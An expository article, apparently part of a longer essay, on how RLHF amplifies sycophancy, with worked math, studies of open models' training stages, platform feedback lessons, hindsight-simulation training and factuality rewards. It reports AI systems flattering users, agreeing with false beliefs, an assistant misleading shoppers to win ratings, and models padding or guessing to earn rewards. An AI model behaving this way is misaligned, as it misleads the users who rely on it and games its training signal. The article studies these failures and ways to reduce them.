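People's taste for flattering answers is often mild. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the flattering assistant's replies only 9% higher than the critical one's. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn such a preference into a much larger change in an assistant's behavior, because the reward ends up in an exponent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works through the mathematics.

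### From choices to probabilities

The formula that ties a reward model's scores to raters' choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *r*(a) and *r*(b) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater picks the first is:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(a) − *r*(b))))

If raters pick an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it in 62 of 100 comparisons, the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer 0.5 higher, because a score gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance of being preferred.

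The developer then trains the assistant to maximize:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained assistant's answers, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability. β is the strength of optimization. A larger β makes it cheaper to move away from the starting model. The assistant that does best on this objective follows the formula used earlier for lost variety, except that β there was the strength of the penalty, the reciprocal of β here:

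new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / *Z*

*Z* is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Consider the user who believes that antibiotics clear colds. Suppose the starting model agrees with them 30% of the time and corrects them 70% of the time. To keep the sums short, assume that every agreeing answer earns a reward of 0.5 and every correcting answer earns 0. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the result.

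- With β = 1, agreement has a weight of 0.30 × e^0.5 = 0.49 and correction a weight of 0.70. The rate of agreement becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.70), or 41%.
- With β = 4, agreement has a weight of 0.30 × e^2 = 2.22, and the rate becomes 2.22 / (2.22 + 0.70), or 76%.

Accuracy on this question falls from 70% to 24%, although the raters still prefer agreement by only 62 to 38. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), which is 1.65 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 4.

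### When a behaviour grows

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result, which doesn't need equal rewards within each group. Let *g* be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for any other. Under the formula above, the new average of *g* is the old average of *g* × e^(β × reward), divided by *Z*. Subtracting the old average of *g* leaves:

change in the rate = Cov(*g*, e^(β × reward)) / *Z*

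Because *Z* is always positive, training increases a behaviour exactly when the behaviour covaries positively with e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers. For agreement, the covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have a high e^(β × reward). The same rule holds for any behaviour one can score, such as using exclamation marks or saying goodbye.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, with a starting rate of *p*, the result becomes:

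change in the rate = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *Z*

*M*₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among answers that show the behaviour, and *M*₀ is the average among the rest. In the antibiotics case with β = 1, this gives a rise of 0.21 × (1.65 − 1) / 1.19, or 11 percentage points, from 30% to 41%.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the starting model is undecided and shrinks toward zero as it becomes sure. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief has few agreeing answers for training to promote. Shapira and colleagues write that confidence of this kind effectively eliminates the effect. That depends on how strong the optimization is, as the same reward gap of 0.5 shows:

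| Agreement at the start | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |

So knowledge protects an assistant against mild optimization, but a strong enough push can still overcome it.

The direction of the effect can change when rewards vary among answers of the same kind. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an unusually kind and clear one, scores 3. Corrections then average only 0.3, and with β = 0.5 agreement rises from 30% to 34%. But with β = 2 it falls to 7%, because the exponent heavily weights the rare excellent correction. The reverse can happen if a few flattering answers score extremely well.

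### Picking the best of several answers

Keeping the highest-scoring of *N* answers, the other method that Gao and colleagues tried, leaves the assistant itself unchanged. For this method the theorem is:

change in the rate = *N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N* − 1))

An answer's rank, *U*, is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Raising *U* to a power has much the same effect as the exponential, because when *N* is large, only answers ranked near the top get much weight.

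If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the method picks an agreeing answer whenever the assistant writes at least one. For the user with the cold, the chance of that with *N* answers is 1 − 0.7^*N*, which is 51% for two answers, 76% for four and over 99% for sixteen. Only the order of the scores matters, so a gap of 0.01 would reduce accuracy as much as a gap of 0.5. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, which makes the effect smaller.

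### How raters' bias enters the reward

Shapira and colleagues show that a reward model's preference for agreement comes only from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough of them, the reward gap equals the log odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over mixed pairs. In the antibiotics case, the gap is log(62/38), or about 0.5.

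An average of log-odds can favor a different kind of answer than a count of wins does. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons with corrections, but its average reward is slightly lower, so a developer who only counted wins would misjudge the gap in reward.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because that person's false belief then affects both. They haven't tested this, but people who press the thumbs-up button on a live assistant are judging answers to their own prompts.

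The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions from standard tests of knowledge and added a hint of the user's view, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average.

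On the other 60% to 70%, correction scored higher, so training against these reward models should make an assistant more willing to correct people on most such questions. As the theory predicts, increasing *N* in the best-of-*N* method made agreement more common on prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the rest.

The share is less certain. The largest reward model had only about 7 billion parameters, and commercial ones can be far bigger. The instructions to support the user may also have made the answers more upbeat, so some of the extra reward may have been for tone. At least one question, about the assistant's favourite colour, contained no false belief to correct.

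### The smallest penalty that works

If the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, the developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues look for the correction that stops agreement from rising above its starting rate and otherwise changes the trained assistant as little as possible. The answer is a fixed penalty on every answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × log(*M*₁ / *M*₀), or zero if that is negative

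In the antibiotics case, λ equals the unearned reward for agreeing, 0.5, for any β. With the penalty, the rate of agreement stays at 30%.

That is also the penalty's most obvious limit, since the assistant still misleads this user three times in ten. The penalty keeps training from making the assistant worse, but it doesn't correct errors or misleading behavior that the model already had.

It also requires two judgments that are hard to automate. The first is whether the user's belief is false, because penalizing all agreement would teach the assistant to contradict people who are right. The second is whether the assistant is agreeing, and a detector can miss subtle forms of agreement, such as leaving out an inconvenient fact. An assistant trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

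Working out a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all of them, which would be too strong where the reward gap is small and too weak where it is large. The researchers didn't train a model with either version. They cite an earlier experiment in which Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward and then picking the best of *N* answers.

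### Is the preference stage to blame?

The theory shows what a biased reward can do, but a sycophantic assistant might have acquired the habit some other way. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), published in November, Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They used three tests:

- **Giving in** counts how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user disputes it.
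- **Opinions** counts how often it sides with a view the user has stated, where 50% would be neutral.
- **Advice** averages several measures of whether it validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Raw text only | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
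| Giving in | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Giving in | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

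After imitation training, every model had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came afterward, when the model practised tasks whose answers a program can check. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

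The 92% understates the preference stage's importance, because an unbiased model would not score zero on every test. On opinions, Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between training on raw text and the end of preference training, and the preference stage contributed 7.2 of those points, more than a third. The averages for advice also obscure larger changes. When a forum had judged people to be in the wrong, preference training raised OLMo 3's rate of validating them from 74% to 88% of replies, while SmolLM3's rate fell by ten points.

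Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a pattern of activity inside each model associated with siding with the user, and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. Imitation data triggered it about as strongly as preference data did, and the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many imitation examples. A reader might object that this evidence deserves little weight, since the datasets with the highest scores included school arithmetic problems about a farmer.

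The pattern came from examples that open with a user's biography, so it may partly detect named people and cheerful wording. Counting examples is also a poor guide, because in preference training a model learns from the difference between two answers. In all three models, the preferred answers triggered the pattern more than the rejected ones.

### Whose preferences were they?

Almost none of the preference data in this study came from users. Tülu 3's came from a synthetic pipeline (*Tulu 3*, 2024). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored answers to about 271,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring answer to each became the preferred one (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2025). SmolLM3 reused this data, with new answers for part of it. Many of Olmo 3's pairs used no judge. A large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the preferred answer, and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected one (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

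The study therefore can't show what live ratings do to an assistant, but it does show that a model can become sycophantic without them. However, Yang and colleagues note that leading commercial models wrote much of the imitation data and had been through preference training themselves, so some of the sycophancy that the open models copied could have started with people's approval.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a different result for the same OLMo 3 models in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had the user object in one of 11 ways. OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time after imitation training and 32% after preference training. Tülu 3 gave in slightly less after preference training, as it did in Yang and colleagues' test.

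Blank and colleagues traced the rise to the choice of models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B writes better answers than Qwen3 0.6B, but it was 22.5 times as likely to give in. Training only on pairs in which the larger model's answer was preferred to the smaller model's produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. Training a model to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half of the original rise.

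None of the roughly 260,000 pairs openly showed a model giving in to a user, and only 11 involved a user correcting a fact. The reward that best explains such labels is high for anything the large model does more often than the small one, including giving in. The same exponential mechanism applies here, although no rater ever expressed the preference for agreement that this reward contains.

Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals named a specific wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation, and OLMo 3 already gave in to 60.5% of them after imitation training. Blank and colleagues' objections could be as simple as telling the model it was wrong, which left more room for a rise. The theory predicts a change in the odds, and a rise from 12% to 32% multiplies the odds by about 3.5, while a rise from 60.5% to 63.8% multiplies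 them by only 1.15. Tülu 3's rise on opinions, from 84.8% to 92.0%, doubles the odds.

### What people's own choices reward

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined choices that people actually made. They had a language model grade how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation.

| Dataset | Preferred answer validates more | Equal | Preferred answer validates less |
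|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (paid panel in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. A 59% preference corresponds roughly to a reward gap of 0.36, a little below the 0.5 in the antibiotics case. But the figures include many users who were right, and the preference for validation was often strongest among them. A reward model could still learn from those cases to score agreement higher, and then do the same when users are wrong.

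Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to live feedback, because people vote on answers to their own prompts. When users made invalid moral claims, the more validating answer won by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but lost by 2.3 in Community Alignment. This fits the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts. However, the datasets differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of them.

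Researchers trained a small Llama model on grades from a language model. Some of the grading instructions stressed a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and others stressed the opposite. The instructions for social harmony told the grader to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies when the instructions stressed the value, compared with 36.9% when they stressed the opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to increase such agreement, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

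Placing a short profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, without any training. It raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were synthetic and the questions were written to elicit inappropriate agreement, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller. Still, the result is consistent with OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse.

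### What follows for training on approval

The formula needs a starting rate and a reward gap. The open models show that raw text and imitation can set a high starting rate before any training on preferences. Shapira's and Blank's experiments show that a reward gap moves the rate in the direction the theory predicts, whether the gap comes from human raters or from the choice of models that wrote the data.

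So a developer can't infer from an assistant's sycophancy that users' ratings caused it, and removing the ratings may leave most of the sycophancy in place. The evidence from open models doesn't rule out that live ratings contribute, because none of those models were trained on them. To measure how much live ratings add, a developer would have to train the same model with and without its users' ratings, and test both versions on false beliefs like the one about antibiotics.

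## Can better feedback from users repair the signal?

If users' ratings push an assistant toward pleasing falsehoods, its developer could keep collecting feedback but ask users a different question, or ask later, once they have had time to think or to find out how things went. Video sites and social networks have been trying this for more than a decade.

### From clicks to stars

According to YouTube's history of its recommendations, the company realized in 2011 that a click doesn't mean someone watched the video. Its example is a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps landing on videos of people in their bedrooms talking about it. In 2012 YouTube added watch time (how long people spend on a video) to its signals. Views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube kept the change.

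People stay up late watching things they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave the video four or five stars. Most people don't answer, so a model predicts how they would have rated the video. Fortune (2019) reported that the company was also working on a measure called "quality watch time" but hadn't decided how it would work. YouTube's help pages now list long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the system's two goals.

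Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were using surveys about individual posts or videos. A platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas thumbs-ups come only from people who choose to give them. But predictions of how users will answer these surveys are weak, and at one platform they typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. The wording of a survey also matters a great deal. People rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three positive options in between.

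User surveys can help a platform show less misinformation. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it expected users to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. However, former employees have said that Facebook chose another survey question, whether a post was "good for the world", because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, users' answers were useful in that case because the company already had some idea of which posts were false.

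YouTube acknowledges that someone may be "very satisfied" by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but it doesn't want to recommend them. Human evaluators therefore judge whether videos on such subjects are accurate and trustworthy, and YouTube uses a model to extend their judgments to the rest of the site. The result can override clicks, watch time and star ratings.

A platform can sometimes get a better signal by waiting longer before it measures the results. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. A one-month A/B test would have favored removing the filters. Waiting helps because people can recognize clickbait once they have clicked on it, and they eventually tire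 of it.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how closely Twitter's ranking matched what its users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users answered questions about each tweet without knowing which list it came from.

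The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Users' answers about the tweets | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author is angry | +0.47 |
| Author is angry (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
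| Reader feels better about the other side afterward | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own experiments, engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet overall, users barely preferred the tweets it selected to a plain list of recent tweets, and for political tweets they preferred the plain list.

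The researchers then built a third list from the same tweets, using the ten that each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking. But it was also more one-sided, because almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility toward the user's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

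This analysis was exploratory and had only about twenty tweets per user, half of them picked by engagement ranking. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that users wanted to see. The researchers also tried a version that broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility toward the other side without showing users more tweets from their own side. The improvement came from a rule that the researchers added and users hadn't asked for, though by users' own ratings, they wanted the selected tweets just as much.

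### How more use can mean less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model how a platform can go wrong even if its only goal is to make people happy. They treat each user as two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective one that looks ahead. They compare the platform to a kind host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest hadn't wanted to finish it.

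The user goes through a series of items, such as videos. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then takes the next one without thinking.

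A visit has two phases. The reflective self enjoys 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it wants to leave, but it can't until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes *p*/(1 − *p*) further items on average, each of which costs *W*. Therefore:

average length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

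If the value is negative, the reflective self stays away altogether. Suppose *v* is 1.6, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its items harder to resist:

| Chance that an item hooks the user (*p*) | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4/5 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

An engineer who saw only the middle column would think each change was an improvement, until the user suddenly left. The platform could also have reached eight items per visit by holding the reflective self's interest for longer. With *p* at 0 and *q* at 0.875, visits are just as long, but each visit is worth 4.8. The engineer couldn't tell the two cases apart from the length of the visit, but could by asking the reflective self.

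Gripping items are often more enjoyable, so a strong pull isn't always bad. If *v* = 1.6 + 0.8*p*, the user does best at *p* = 1/2, where a visit is worth 4. The longest visits, at more than 11 items, are still worth nothing.

The model describes late-night scrolling well, and probably some conversations with AI companions. It fits the user with the cold less well. That user's impulsive and reflective selves both believe that antibiotics cure colds, so the reflective self would also approve of answer A, which names an antibiotic.

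### Judging after the consequences

Another proposal is to show people an answer's consequences before they rate it. This comes close to measuring utility, which William Cooper wanted to use instead of topical relevance. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing raters to bad ones would be unethical, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences.

Their main experiment used a simulated shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where only the assistant knows which products have the feature a customer needs, such as 8K resolution in a television. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy, and chose which shop had served it better. In the ordinary version it made this last choice straight after the conversations, and in the hindsight version only after being told whether its purchase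 had the required feature. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and trained small Llama models on them.

An assistant can raise a customer's expectations by exaggerating, but the simulated outcome doesn't depend on its claims, so exaggerating no longer improves its rating. The study scored a purchase −1 if it lacked the required feature, and otherwise as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. With immediate ratings, one model's average score ended at −0.71, although its customers were almost perfectly satisfied. With hindsight ratings, the score was 0.18.

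Next, 200 people shopped with help from another trained model. Each person gave one rating after the conversation and another after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

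The first ratings of the honest assistant and the misleading one were almost the same, so a thumbs-up button at the end of the conversation would hardly have distinguished them. Although the people in this study were role-playing and didn't spend their own money, their second ratings of the two assistants differed greatly.

The method depends on the simulator, but less than one might expect. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, the purchase score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to simulate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulation.

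How much the simulation reveals also matters. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight said only the $950 one was suitable. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain, because using the dishwasher would never reveal the $180 overpayment. The researchers also tested a version that reveals everything about all the products, and it brought ratings and real value closer together, but shoppers rarely get that much information.

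### Hindsight about a cold

With real hindsight, the user would favor answer A, because they took the antibiotic and recovered. A simulation can improve the feedback a little, because the rater can compare what happens after A with what happens after B, the answer explaining that antibiotics don't work on colds.

In the earlier example, raters chose the agreeing answer, A, 62% of the time, a reward gap of 0.5. Suppose that the antibiotic causes a noticeable side effect in one simulation in ten, and that raters then choose B. In the other nine, both colds clear up at the same speed, and raters choose based on which conversation they liked. Raters now choose A in 0.9 × 62%, or 56%, of comparisons, and the reward gap shrinks to about 0.23. With the optimization strength β at 4, training would raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 52%, instead of the 76% reached without hindsight. Hindsight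 prevents much of the damage in this example, but the assistant still ends up less accurate than before training.

The result depends on how accurate the simulator is about medicine. If it reflects the user's belief, it will show people recovering sooner after A, and hindsight will make the signal worse. A more accurate simulator could show the rater that the cold would have cleared up anyway. That should favor B, but the correction would then come from medical information in the simulator, which the developer could have used to check the answer directly.

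### Watching people read

Few users rate answers, so some researchers are looking for signals that users give without being asked. Meta tried this by predicting thumbs-ups and continued chats. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers as they read assistants' answers, and used webcams to estimate where they were looking.

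The team tested its method on 695 tasks in which workers compared two assistants. A reward model given only the text predicted a worker's choice 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, while one also given the mouse and eye data did so 64% of the time. The mouse data helped more than the eye data, partly because people have to scroll through long answers. Eight language models trained on the second model's predictions improved nearly three times as much as they did with the text-only model.

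These traces could replace many ratings if users agree to the recording, but they predict the same preferences that ratings record. The researchers deliberately picked topics that the workers had heard of but didn't know well, and the answers rarely contained errors that such readers would notice. Measuring attention better, like correcting clicks for their position on the page, gives a more precise estimate of what people like.

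### What people say and what they reward

A developer could instead ask people what they value in general and reward that. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) compares what 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset said they wanted from an assistant with how they rated 29,347 answers.

People gave being "factual and informative" an average importance of 89 out of 100, which placed it second of seven qualities. But length, which the survey didn't cover, was the feature most strongly associated with higher ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt got about 5.6 more points out of 100. Lists and headings added about two points. Cautious wording made almost no difference, although people had given safety an average importance of 80.

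People who said they cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that *other* people had perceived as strong in it, so their stated priorities carried some information. But they judged these qualities partly by appearance. They perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names was almost unrelated to that impression. Rewarding answers that seem factual could therefore teach an assistant to write longer ones. The study didn't check whether answers were true, so it can't show how much people reward accuracy itself.

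Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations favored longer answers less in later ones. Even so, personal information of any kind added at most 0.13 percentage points to the accuracy of predicting people's choices, whereas a better general model with no personal information added 1.11 points.

Votes from a large public are another possible source of feedback. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, September 2026) analyzed 1.17 million answers on the question sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. The researchers ranked answers by votes within each question, so that popular questions wouldn't dominate, and asked language models to write answers aimed at four levels of popularity. For higher levels, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among the real answers, votes were associated more with emotion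 and memorable phrasing, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. The researchers used the models' answers to derive a rule for predicting popularity, but it was useless on real answers, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.10.

The study measured what models write when they try to be popular, which may differ from what they reward as judges. Still, it suggests that replacing an AI judge with public votes would change the style that training rewards, without necessarily making answers more accurate. Whether an answer relies on argument or emotion doesn't determine whether it is correct, but a vote for a vivid story about an antibiotic curing someone's cold would reward the false belief that antibiotics cure colds.

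### Which mistakes users discover

Users' considered judgment is most useful for correcting their impulses. For example, Twitter users said they didn't want the angry political tweets that kept them on the site, and Facebook users eventually lost interest in clickbait.

Flattery is a harder case. Users helped expose the flattering GPT-4o update within days, although it had done well in A/B tests. But participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often mistook flattery for objectivity, and the researchers didn't ask them again a week later. Some people may recognize flattery only after they follow the advice and it goes badly.

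In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant, Claude, might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found a risk of severe belief distortion in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they analyzed. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average.

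The pattern differed by type of harm when the conversation showed that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent a personal message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Approval fell below average among users whose actions or value judgments had gone wrong in this way, but stayed above average among those who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it. The exact rates are unreliable because the cases are rare, were labeled automatically, and come only from people who chose to leave a rating. But the direction is consistent with the examples of YouTube's satisfied flat-earthers and the customer with the overpriced dishwasher.

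Delayed ratings are therefore worth collecting when a wrong answer will become obvious to the user, such as when a program doesn't run or a phone turns out not to support 5G. They add little when the user can't tell what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a cold would have cleared up without treatment.

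## Can accuracy itself be the training signal?

When users can't spot a mistake themselves, someone or something else has to check the answer. The developer can then reward the assistant for answers that pass.

### Answers a program can check

In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with a known one, and in programming it can run the model's code against tests. The model earns 1 point for passing and 0 for failing. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from this kind of training.

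The program checks only the final answer. *FARCA* (2026) points out that a model can guess or invent facts along the way and still earn the reward if that answer happens to be right. For example, a model asked whether antibiotics cure colds could reason that doctors stopped using antibiotics years ago, answer "no" and earn the full reward.

Short factual questions are a little harder to grade, because "Fleming" and "Sir Alexander Fleming" are the same answer. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), rewarding only exact matches with the reference answer raised a Llama model's accuracy on one set of questions from 30% to 32%. Rewarding answers that a language model judged to mean the same thing as the reference raised it to 46%. Exact matching had rewarded the model too rarely for it to learn much. Developers therefore have a good reason to use a judge even when they have a reference answer.

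### Checking a long answer claim by claim

An answer of several paragraphs has no single result to compare with a reference. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a reward from its individual claims instead. They started with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and about 7,000 synthetic questions that call for facts. For 3,000 of these, the model wrote ten answers each, reasoning in writing first, and then learned to imitate the most accurate one. The other 4,000 were for reinforcement learning:

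1. The model writes four answers to a question.
2. A larger language model splits each answer into claims that someone could verify.
3. A Google search looks for evidence on each claim.
4. The larger model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Another model judges whether the whole answer is better than a reference answer to the same question.
6. A formula turns these verdicts into a reward. Training makes answers that score above the average of the four more likely, and the others less likely.

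The formula is:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the reference, otherwise 0)

*T* is the number of claims, and *F* is the number that are supported. The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are supported. The second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ.

The researchers tried several combinations. These are averages over six tests, with GPT-4o choosing between the trained model's answers and the original's:

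| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% by definition |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GPT-4o rated the most accurate and detailed answers lowest. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" said he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer, which seems worthwhile. The researchers made that version their main model.

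An independent attempt to reproduce the method got much weaker results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five such methods. For this one, they used a tenth of the original training and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. Longer training might have worked, so this doesn't refute the original result.

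But the reproduction found two problems. About 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Other models padded their answers about as often, so the reward didn't cause the padding, but it didn't discourage it either. The retrained model also attempted many more short questions that it couldn't answer. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, its correct answers rose from 3% to 5% and its wrong answers from 15% to 53%. The imitation stage may explain much of this, because the reinforcement learning that followed barely changed the model's accuracy on short questions.

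### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. An answer earns 1 point if a language model finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. A single contradiction makes the reward 0, however many true claims the answer contains.

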